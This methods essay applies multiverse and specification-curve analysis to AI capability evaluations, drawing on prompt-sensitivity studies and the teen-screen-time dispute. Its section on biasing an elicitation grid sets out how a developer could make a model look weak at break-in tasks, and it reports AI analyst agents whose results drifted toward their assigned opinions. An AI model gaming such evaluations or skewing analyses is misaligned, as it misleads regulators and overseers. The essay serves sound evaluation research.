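Options may not be equivalent because they measure the concept with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or differ greatly in precision. Misclassifying them as equivalent in even a few choices can make most of the multiverse unjustified, because the number of combinations multiplies with each choice. If five choices have two options each and only one option is justified for each choice, only one of the 32 combinations is justified, or 3%. With three options each, it is one of 243. Steegen et al. expected most multiverses to be smaller than theirs, but Rohrer and colleagues report later ones with thousands or even billions of models.

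Rohrer and colleagues find the three types sensible in theory but hard to apply. They expect uncertain choices to be common, and point out that without preregistration a researcher could decide what counts as equivalent after seeing which results are convenient. Researchers have already disagreed about which specifications belong in a curve. Declaring the grid in advance, with a reason for each classification, at least prevents a tester from reclassifying options after seeing the scores.

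### From analysis choices to elicitation choices

Most multiverse analyses rework existing data, whereas elicitation choices affect how the data are generated. The idea still applies to elicitation. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method for several disciplines, Short et al. (2026) include data collection among the stages at which researchers make discretionary choices. But every new cell in an elicitation grid needs new runs, while Steegen et al. could analyse data from the same 502 women 210 times.

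The delimiter, the character that separates parts of a prompt, such as a colon or a dash after the word "Task", is a clear example of a type E choice. Both versions give the model the same task, and no theory of capability favours either, so a tester can include both in the same grid. The tester only expects them to be equivalent, however. If a model reliably does better with the dash, testing both shows a difference that testing a single prompt would have missed.

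The token budget is type N. The payroll test from the first section measures what a model can do in a short, cheap attempt if the budget is 200,000 tokens, and in a long, expensive one if it is ten million. Both budgets are valid, but averaging their scores makes as little sense as averaging the two halves of the car curve. The tester should report the budgets separately or plot the score against the budget. The same applies to the number of attempts and to fine-tuning, which only some of the people who might misuse a model can do.

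Other type N options are defective. A scorer that rejects correct answers over stray spaces, as METR's did, should not be in the same grid as one that accepts them. Options can also differ in precision. If the true success rate is 30%, a score from 20 independent tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 200 tasks. In a grid that mixes the two, most of the extreme scores will come from the cells with few tasks, so each cell should have the same number of tasks.

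Scaffolds are often type U. METR's preliminary results suggest that the better of its two scaffolds depends on the model, so a tester could hardly predict which would suit a new model, or whether the gap would be large. Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule, the tester would run both and report the results separately. A choice can change type as evidence builds up. If one scaffold did worse than another on model after model, testers who want to know the most a model can do could stop including it.

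### A skilled attacker and a typical user

How to classify a choice also depends on the estimand. Suppose a tester gives a model 50 tasks like the payroll break-in under two prompts, two scaffolds and two token budgets, and gets these invented scores:

| Position on the curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks solved** | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 22% | 30% | 34% | 52% |
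| Prompt | short | short | long | long | short | long | short | long |
| Scaffold | bare | elaborate | elaborate | bare | bare | bare | elaborate | elaborate |
| Token budget | small | small | small | small | large | large | large | large |

The budget separates the lower half of the curve from the upper half. The elaborate scaffold helps a lot with a large budget but makes little difference with a small one. The median, 16%, falls in the gap between the two budgets' scores and isn't close to the score of any configuration.

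If *s*(*c*) is the model's true success rate under configuration *c*, the best score a skilled actor could reach is the maximum of *s*(*c*) over all configurations that actor could build. In the invented table, the estimate of this maximum is 52%. The tester should confirm that estimate on held-out tasks and treat it as a lower bound.

The score a typical user gets is a weighted average, Σ *w*(*c*) × *s*(*c*), where *w*(*c*) is the share of users who work with configuration *c* and *s*(*c*) is the model's score in that configuration. Suppose 70% of users write a short prompt in a bare scaffold with a small budget, 20% do the same with a large budget, and 10% use the best configuration. The average is 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 22% + 0.1 × 52%, or about 12%. To estimate it, the tester needs data on how people use the model, which extra runs can't provide.

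One model solves 52% of the tasks or 12% of them, and both figures are correct. The short prompt belongs in a grid about typical users because many of them would write it. It is an inferior option in a grid about skilled attackers, and leaving it out wouldn't change the maximum. A threshold meant to guard against capable attackers should be based on the 52%, while the 12% is more useful for forecasting how often ordinary customers will get a working exploit.

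Social scientists have exaggerated uncertainty by mixing estimands. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse analysis whose results seemed highly unstable, until a critic chose one clear estimand and found that many of the models, which had produced much of the instability, were no longer justified. An elicitation grid that pools attackers with casual users would exaggerate the uncertainty about an AI model in the same way.

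### What could replace "no effect"

Simonsohn and colleagues could simulate data in which hurricane names have no effect by shuffling the names. This method doesn't work for tests of hacking skills, because shuffling the results doesn't show how a model without those skills would perform. The closest equivalent is the hypothesis that the model never succeeds, which a single genuine success refutes.

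People who use the joint test for its original purpose also disagree about it. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the specr software, explains that the developers long hesitated to include the test because it is futile if the specifications aren't equivalent. They eventually added it because users kept asking. Semken and Rossell (2022) warn that inference from the curve can produce severe biases and false positives when some specifications adjust for the wrong variables.

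For a capability test, the most useful substitute is the capability threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 40% of such tasks, and the developer has to show that its model falls short in every declared configuration. The developer must then reject the hypothesis that the true rate is at least 40% in at least one configuration. If the tasks count as independent, a test of 50 tasks rules out a rate of 40% or more in a given configuration at the 5% level when the model solves 13 or fewer (26%). In the invented table, the five lowest-scoring configurations pass. The scores of 30% and 34% are below the threshold, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the 52% is above it. The developer needs no correction for running eight tests, because it has to pass all of them. But every added configuration is another chance to fail, which gives the developer a reason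 to declare only a few.

Shuffling can still test whether the configuration matters at all. For each task, the tester randomly reassigns the eight results among the eight configurations, then recalculates the scores and records the gap between the highest and the lowest. Repeating this 500 times shows how large a gap luck alone would produce. If the tasks in the invented example were equally hard, this gap would average about 16 percentage points, far less than the observed 48.

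A tester can also compare two models on the same grid by shuffling the labels that show which model produced each result. This tests the hypothesis that the new model is no better than the old one, and the median difference across the cells can serve as the test statistic, much as in the hurricane study. This method would suit organisations that track progress from model to model. It can't replace the comparison with a threshold, because a new model may be no better than an old one that was already above the threshold.

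## The dispute over teenagers and screens, and how a grid can be cherry-picked

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used a specification curve on three surveys to study whether teenagers who use screens more are less happy. They found a link but considered it too small to justify a change in policy. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors ran their own curve on the same surveys and found a substantial link between social media use and poor mental health in girls. Both teams reported a grid of results, but they disagreed because their grids contained different analyses.

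### Two curves from the same surveys

Orben details the first curve in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis. The surveys, two American and one British, covered 355,358 adolescents between 2007 and 2016. She varied which questions measured well-being, which kind of technology use she examined, and whether she controlled for background factors such as family income. Earlier researchers had chosen and combined the well-being questions freely, so she allowed the average of any combination.

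In the British survey, teenagers answered 24 questions about their well-being, and their caregivers answered 25 others about them. Any combination of questions from either set could serve as a measure, which gives (2²⁴ − 1) + (2²⁵ − 1) measures. With six measures of technology use, and with or without controls, there were 603,979,752 specifications. Orben ran 20,004 of them, using single questions, established scales and random combinations. The American surveys had 372 and 40,966 specifications.

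Each result is a standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which well-being differs when technology use is one standard deviation higher. The medians were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Orben ran the same analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. In one American survey, eating potatoes had almost as negative a link with well-being as technology use did, and in the British survey wearing glasses had a more negative one. She also simulated 500 datasets per survey in which technology use and well-being were unrelated, and none produced a median as large as the observed one, so there probably was a link and the dispute was about its size.

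Twenge and colleagues reproduced these results with the original settings. They then changed four choices.

| Choice | Orben and Przybylski | Twenge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | All activities in one curve, including television | Each digital activity separately |
| Sex | Girls and boys together | Girls and boys separately |
| Controls | None, or a full set that included closeness to parents | No controls that social media might itself affect |
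| Well-being scales | A scale with many subscales could dominate | Equal treatment for each scale |

For girls and social media, the medians now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24. In a regression without controls, coefficients of that size would account for about 1% to 6% of the variation in mental health. Twenge and colleagues pointed out that these links were stronger than those between mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use.

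The first two changes alter the question being asked. Orben's breakdown shows that social media had a more negative link with well-being than technology in general did, with medians of −0.031 and −0.056 in the two surveys that asked about it separately. Her overall medians combined those results with results for weekend television and owning a computer, which had almost no link. Sex also appeared to matter. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, another specification-curve study, only 16% of the significant models came from boys' data. A parent worried about a daughter's use of social media would learn little from a median for all teenagers and all screens.

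The weighting of the scales is a less obvious choice. Of the 1,667 well-being measures in the British curve, 834 used the caregivers' answers. The median link was about zero for these measures, compared with −0.046 for the teenagers' own answers. Orben had reason to take the caregivers seriously, because a teenager who answers both sets of questions may create a link just by answering in a certain style. But the caregivers' answers made up half of the curve because of how she had sampled the combinations, not because anyone had shown that they deserved half the weight.

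The hardest choice to settle is which controls to include. In the British data, the median was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. If social media makes a girl withdraw from her parents, and this makes her unhappy, then controlling for closeness to parents hides part of the harm. But if girls with distant parents are unhappier anyway and also spend more time online, leaving out that control makes social media look worse than it is. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) used simulations and specification curves to show how ignoring such outside causes biases a model's conclusions. Running more specifications on one round of survey answers can't settle which account is right. Fatigue posed the same problem in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation.

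Rohrer and colleagues use this dispute as an example of a multiverse analysis that failed to persuade. One of those colleagues, Jessica Hullman, writes in her 2026 blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* that she sees no reason why researchers should agree more easily on a set of analyses than on a single one.

### When the grid exaggerates doubt

In the dispute over teenagers and screens, critics said that the grid had hidden an effect. A grid can also exaggerate doubt by combining analyses that estimate different quantities. Auspurg (2025) made this criticism of Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), the political-science multiverse analysis with unstable results mentioned in the previous section. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg and Brüderl had made the same objection in 2021 to a project in which 29 teams analysed the same football data. The teams' results differed much less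 after Auspurg and Brüderl removed the analyses that did not plausibly address the same question.

Critics can cherry-pick too, by narrowing the estimand to a definition that excludes inconvenient models. In both disputes, reporting the whole grid stopped researchers from picking a favourite result from it, but they could still choose which analyses the grid included.

### Twenty-eight fairness scores for one model

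Machine-learning researchers have shown how much room this leaves for manipulation. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) trained models on US census data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored each model's fairness by comparing its true and false positive rates across racial groups and taking the larger gap. A score of 0 means the groups have equal rates, and 1 is the worst possible score.

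Nine design choices produced 61,440 models. Three more choices affected only the evaluation. An evaluator could compare every racial group separately or merge all minorities into one group. They could keep or drop the groups that the developer left out of the training data. They could also test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score each model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of these scores were at least 0.9 apart.

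Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair. For instance, merging all minorities into one group can hide that a model treats one small group badly. To counter this, they propose publishing all the scores.

They strongly discourage some of the 28 options, such as leaving out minority groups, and a score for Los Angeles measures something different from a score for everyone. Auspurg's objection would therefore apply if someone read the spread as uncertainty about a model's fairness. The spread is better read as a measure of how much a dishonest evaluator could change the score by choosing among the options.

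The way they divided the data into training and test sets affected fairness more than any other design choice. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation on its own, which surprised them. A developer who listed fewer choices for a grid could easily have left it out.

### How to bias an elicitation grid

Suppose a developer wants its model to look weak at break-ins like the payroll task. It has promised to publish every cell of a grid, but it chooses which options the grid includes. It could bias the results in at least five ways.

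- It can omit a choice that matters. The grid might vary the prompt, the temperature and the order of the instructions but run every cell in a bare scaffold. Readers would see dozens of scores and might not notice that an elaborate scaffold was missing.
- It can pad the grid with weak variants, such as many rewordings of a prompt that the model tends to refuse.
- It can tune some cells badly. An elaborate scaffold is then on the list, but it has a bug or suits a different model, and its low score appears to show that scaffolds don't help.
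- It can set a low token cap for the whole grid. Nearly every cell will then fail, and readers may mistake the agreement between cells for a robust result.
- It can treat failed runs selectively. If 10 of 50 runs succeed, 25 fail and 15 crash, the score is 20% when crashes count as failures and 29% when the tester excludes them. The developer can choose the first rule, or discard a whole cell as faulty when its score is too high.

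A campaigner who wants an alarming result can use some of the same methods in reverse, such as excluding crashed runs, but only the developer benefits from a low token cap or a broken scaffold.

Suppose a grid has 20 cells, covering every combination of five prompts, two scaffolds and two token budgets. The model scores above the capability threshold in five cells, or 25%. The developer then pads the grid with 20 paraphrases of the weakest prompt, which never passes, and runs each with both scaffolds and both budgets. This adds 80 cells, all below the threshold, so the pass rate falls to 5% even though the model and its highest score haven't changed. If a campaigner had instead padded the original grid with 80 close copies of the five successful cells, 85% would pass.

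This is likely to mislead readers. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an "illusion of probability", in which people assume the result a multiverse produces most often is the one most likely to be right. The alternative is to treat any result as possible if it occurs in even one justified cell. This suits capability tests well, because a genuine success proves much more than a failure.

If a regulator wants the share of cells that pass, the tester can average within each group of similar options before averaging across groups. In the padded grid, the weakest prompt and its paraphrases have a pass rate of zero. The other four prompts pass in 5 of their 16 cells, or 31.25%. Counting the weakest prompt and its paraphrases as one prompt, and giving all five prompts equal weight, brings the share back to 25%. Twenge and colleagues did something similar when they treated the well-being scales equally.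 But somebody has to decide which prompts count as paraphrases of each other, and averaging can't supply results for a scaffold the developer never included.

### The m-value

A related approach is to check whether a reported result is typical of the results that its authors could have reported. For this purpose, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, introduced the m-value, short for multiverse value. It is the probability that an analysis drawn from the plausible ones gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. With a p-value, the analysis stays fixed and the data vary. With an m-value, the data stay fixed and the analysis varies. If *T*(*A*) is the result of analysis *A* and *t*₀ is the reported result, then

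*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}.

The doubling is there because a result can be extreme in either direction. Orben did an earlier version of this calculation in her chapter. She took a 2017 analysis of social media by Twenge and colleagues and placed it at the 12th percentile of one American survey's curve. That corresponds to an m-value of about 0.24, which isn't extreme.

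Calculating an m-value requires knowing which analyses researchers might plausibly choose, and how often. Miao and colleagues estimate this with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap, in which AI agents make the choices and record each one. They tried it on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, a question that 42 human teams had already studied with the same survey data.

They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three personas: a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws, one who wants looser laws, and one with no stated opinion. Each persona had 20 runs. In each run, the agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. This produced about 6,000 analyses. GPT-5.4 then rejected those with major errors, which left 4,392. The whole exercise cost about $100.

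The agents with opposing opinions got nearly identical results in the first round. By the tenth their results differed, and the gap widened when each agent chose one analysis to report. It reached 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views, although nobody had told the agents to look for a particular answer. Checking the final reports would not have revealed this. In 31 of the 40 reports sampled across this and three other research questions, most reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics found no major error.

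If the human results were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have one below 0.01. Of the 897 human results, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

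Human results could also look extreme because people use methods that the agents never try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that did not appear among the agents' analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents work on six hypotheses about financial markets and found that they explored a narrower range of choices than human teams had. If the agents' range is too narrow, more human results will fall outside it, even without selective reporting. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference distribution with a different model and agent software, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line, but the two systems may miss the same methods.

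The choice of personas also matters. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used about 5,000 runs to compare personas that ranged from sceptical of a hypothesis to openly looking for support for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the dataset. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. So whoever writes the personas can shift the distribution that an m-value depends on, much as whoever designs the grid can.

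### Does it work for capability scores?

Miao and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to tests of AI models, where the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. But the two-sided m-value is misleading for capability scores. The highest score among 100 configurations has an m-value of 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, so it looks cherry-picked, even though it matters most for a capability threshold. A developer who reports the median score gets an m-value close to 1 and looks honest, while understating what the model can do. An extreme result is suspicious in the immigration study because the analyses are supposed to answer the same question, whereas a capability score may be extreme simply because the tester found a better scaffold.

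A one-sided version, which gives the share of configurations that score no higher than the reported one, makes more sense. If a developer reports the lowest score in a grid of 20, this share is 0.05, a warning that its configuration was unusually weak. But the developer can defeat this check too by padding the grid. If it adds 80 paraphrases with even lower scores, the share rises to 81/100 = 0.81, and the same reported score looks high. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the comparison configurations. Even then, a high share would show only that the reported configuration was no weaker than most of the ones they chose.

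The agents' search may be more useful than the m-value. A tester could have some agents look for the configuration with the highest score and others imitate typical users, and record everything they try. This would cost far more than the immigration study because every configuration would need new test runs. In that study, fitting another model to existing data cost less than two cents.

### Who writes the list

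Preregistering the grid is the simplest safeguard. A developer that has published its list of cells can't add paraphrases after seeing a high score or quietly drop a cell. The registration should also give the token cap and the rule for crashed runs. But preregistration is only convincing if the developer didn't already know the results. Orben rejected it as a general solution for her field because the surveys were freely available, so researchers couldn't prove that they hadn't already looked at the data. A developer that has been using its own model for months has the same problem, but an independent tester can avoid it by registering a grid before getting access to the model.

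Dividing up the work makes a biased list easier to catch. In Gao and Xiao's system, one AI agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and another removes invalid options before anyone has seen a result. A third agent runs the remaining analyses, and a fourth checks its work. They applied the system to ten management studies for tens of dollars each. In five of them, the original data did not support the study's claim that its findings were robust. A second person reviewing an elicitation grid could catch a broken scaffold or 20 copies of one prompt, but would be less likely to notice that a good scaffold was missing.

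A tester can deal with omissions by letting opponents nominate options. If Orben and Twenge had both contributed to a single list, it would have included separate results for girls and social media from the start. They would still have disagreed about the controls, but readers could have seen how much the results depended on them. In a capability test, the developer, a regulator and an outside critic could each nominate, say, five configurations without having to agree on which were best. If the decision depends on the highest score, a critic needs to get only one strong configuration onto the list, and the developer can't offset it by adding weak ones. A limit on nominations would control the cost of testing. The critic should also supply working code and see the transcripts, since the developer might otherwise run the critic's scaffold badly.

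Complete logs help most with dropped failures and poor tuning. They should cover the trials before the grid as well as the runs in it. Miao and colleagues could separate the agents' exploration from their final choice only because they had recorded every analysis, which human researchers rarely do. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers who use AI analysts should publish the prompts along with the code and data. Logs are useful only if somebody outside the company can read them, and they don't include experiments that staff ran elsewhere. They matter most for a new model, because outsiders have had little chance to learn which configurations suit it, and the developer's trials may be the only evidence of which ones are strong.

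## Testing one model with hundreds of prompts

Prompts are the easiest part of a configuration to vary. Anyone with access to a model can write a new prompt in minutes, and a question-and-answer test needs only a short reply to each. Researchers have therefore tested more variations of prompts than of any other elicitation choice. They have also developed ways to summarise the scores and to estimate them from a small share of the runs.

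### From formatting to wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, began with formatting choices that shouldn't matter, such as whether a prompt labels a text "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:". They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats and defined a model's spread on a task as its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the spread reached 76 percentage points. Most spreads were far smaller, and the median across models was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. The sensitivity persisted in larger models and when prompts included more solved examples.

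Testing every format on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues built a search tool called FormatSpread. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's possible accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It then updates that format's distribution with the results. The search soon stops picking weak formats, but still occasionally tests formats with few results. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. Covering 320 formats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 percentage points, and the largest was 56.

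A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

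Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, also varied the wording. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 175 to 240 per task. For another 14 tasks, they used paraphrases that other researchers had written. The study covered 20 models and about 6.5 million test instances.

Many of the tasks were simple, such as writing a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in that task's instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. The benchmark's own wording wasn't typical either, since in a smaller trial with four OpenAI models it scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

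### The best prompt, the average prompt and a combined score

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different readers need different summaries of these results. They write ε(*M*, *T*, *i*) for the accuracy of model *M* on task *T* with prompt *i*, and *I* for the set of prompts.

| Summary | Formula | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt (MaxP) | max ε(*M*, *T*, *i*) over all *i* in *I* | A company building one product, which can find a good prompt and keep it |
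| Average prompt (AvgP) | Σ ε(*M*, *T*, *i*) / number of prompts in *I* | A model's developer, who wants to know how well it copes with varied wording |
| Combined score (CPS) | MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)] | Someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many uses |

On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but only 0.17 on average. The gap between those scores is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. A hypothetical second model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.60 × (1 − 0.05), or 0.57. The second model is the better choice for a chatbot whose users all write their own prompts, even though Falcon scores higher with its best prompt.

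The combined score would be the wrong measure for a capability threshold because it penalizes a model for succeeding only with a good prompt, and an attacker needs only one good prompt. A developer could also lower the average by adding weak paraphrases to the set. The score on the best prompt suits a threshold better, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking that prompt on new questions.

### How PromptEval fills in the missing scores

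Testing a model with 100 different prompts on every question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, requires about 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the results from a few percent of those answers. Its method, PromptEval, adapts a statistical model that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions, with prompts in place of students.

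In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each prompt *i* has a quality θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

When quality equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises as the prompt gets better or the question gets easier. The method has four steps:

1. Choose which prompt–question pairs to run, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
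2. Run those pairs and fit the θ and β values that make the observed answers most likely.
3. For each prompt, add the correct answers it produced to the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped, then divide by the total number of questions.
4. Sort the estimated scores to get their distribution.

A hypothetical test of 100 questions illustrates what the second and third steps achieve. Results from many other prompts show that half the questions are easy (β = −1) and half are hard (β = 1). The model answers 20 questions with prompt A and 20 with prompt B. By chance, 15 of A's questions are hard, but only 5 of B's are. The model gets 12 right with each prompt, so a simple average would score both at 60%, even though A's questions were harder overall.

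| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions run | 5 easy, 15 hard | 15 easy, 5 hard |
| Correct answers | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Fitted quality θ | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Predicted accuracy on easy questions | 88% | 71% |
| Predicted accuracy on hard questions | 50% | 25% |
| Expected correct answers on the other 80 | 57 | 36 |
| **Estimated score on all 100** | **69%** | **48%** |

Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Results from other prompts show how hard each question is, which makes a small sample from prompt A more informative. Better versions of PromptEval also use features of each prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results from one prompt can help estimate performance on similar ones.

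Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on grids where they already had every answer. For MMLU as a whole, it accurately estimated the distribution over 100 prompts using only as many answers as it takes to run two prompts in full. Within single subjects, 200 answers, or two questions per prompt, were often enough to estimate the median. The top and bottom of the distribution needed more. Polo and colleagues read the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a beginner might get. The 95th percentile matters more for a capability threshold, so testers should expect smaller savings when they estimate it.

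PromptEval's mathematical guarantee holds only as the numbers of prompts and questions grow without limit, and the number of questions that each prompt skips must also grow fast enough. The method assumes that the answers are independent and that the formula above is correct. In that formula, a better prompt helps on every question. A prompt that stops a model from refusing hacking tasks but makes it worse at arithmetic would break this assumption, and PromptEval could then misjudge the model's scores on both kinds of task. PromptEval's advantage over simple averages was also smaller with only 20 prompts.

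PromptEval can't find a good prompt that isn't on its list. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing the set of prompts rather than a single prompt. Any search through a list has the same limit. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that comparing prompts only finds the best of a "limited, arbitrarily chosen set".

Their MMLU data give some idea of when testing with many prompts is worthwhile. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst of 100 prompts was around 10 points for most of the 15 open models. The gap was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. A capability test with a few dozen tasks of one kind is more like a single subject than all of MMLU.

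### Grids with thousands of cells

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of the prompt together: 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways of labelling the answers, seven separators, six answer orders, and either zero or five solved examples. That gives 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The team ran 7,800 questions on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and published the resulting 250 million outputs. At cloud prices, the work would cost more than $25,000.

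Adding five solved examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, but the gap between the best and worst prompts stayed above 20 points on every dataset in that comparison. In the most extreme result, the model OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. That range needs careful interpretation because one of the six answer orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look almost perfect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, that order isn't equivalent to the others, and it belongs in a separate grid.

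Habba and colleagues also compared ways of finding a good prompt with limited testing. Choosing the option with the highest average score for each feature separately worked better than choosing the whole prompt with the highest observed score. The second approach became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. For small models and short questions, a tester can therefore find a strong prompt without testing every combination.

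*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Developers compare small base models to decide which training data to use for a large one. Qian and colleagues varied eight testing choices, including the number of prompts, the question format and the scoring rule. They preferred setups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Combining the best option for each choice produced a setup that placed sixth out of 264.

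Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, and two plausible setups ranked them in nearly opposite orders. Both setups used five solved examples and took each model's best score over several prompts, but they differed in question format, scoring and how they averaged across tasks. Varying only the prompt wording would therefore not have revealed the reversal. Qian and colleagues also found that several prompts gave a better signal than one, but that it mattered little whether they used the average or the maximum. That finding applies to comparing models during training. When a score is judged against a threshold, the choice between average and maximum can change the result.

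Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), took the specification curve directly from psychology. They asked language models to answer survey questions as if they were American voters, and varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. The full grid had 2,592 combinations of settings across six models, and the analysis used 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 election survey.

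To see which choices mattered, they calculated η², the share of the variation in the results that one choice accounts for. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% and the model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications, but on the well-posed questions, the gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real voters. A finding can hold across almost all specifications and still be far off, because they may all share the same error.

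This study's method carries over to capability tests, but its variance shares don't, because it measured simulated opinions. Other researchers have used the method to study anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number seen beforehand. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers 2,430 configurations of an anchoring experiment, with results ranging from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show.

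Selective reporting can also raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them. They used about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Most of the models had published scores above their median score across these prompts. One model could climb from fifth place to third by using its best prompts while the others kept their defaults. Someone who chose the prompts for all six models could put any of them first. Like Gelman and Loken, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that selective reporting need not involve cheating.

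### How much of the effect is bad scoring

Some of the early results may reflect the scoring method more than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts each and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional way compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, or looked for an exact match. The other had a second language model judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

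On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between different prompts' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A well-written set of rules for comparing mathematical answers gave equally steady scores, so testers don't always need a judge model. Sclar and colleagues had relied mainly on option probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues partly on exact matches, so the largest gaps they found may overstate how much the models' abilities depended on the prompt.

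A model's average score can stay steady across prompts even when its individual answers change. When human raters checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports changes in both directions, with models sometimes failing the original wording of a question but passing a paraphrase. If a test is meant to show whether a model can do a particular dangerous task at all, it may be worth trying a few more wordings even if the overall score barely changes.

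### What remains in frontier models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models including two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop from the original score, averaged over the tests.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
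|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Stray characters before or after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Typos lowered scores the most, but a tester looking for a model's best performance wouldn't include them. Paraphrases are more relevant. They hardly affected Claude, but GPT-5 dropped 5.7 points, which is enough to matter near a threshold. However, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its drop might be smaller with full reasoning. They also ran each version only once and reported the worst result in each group, so part of every drop may be due to chance.

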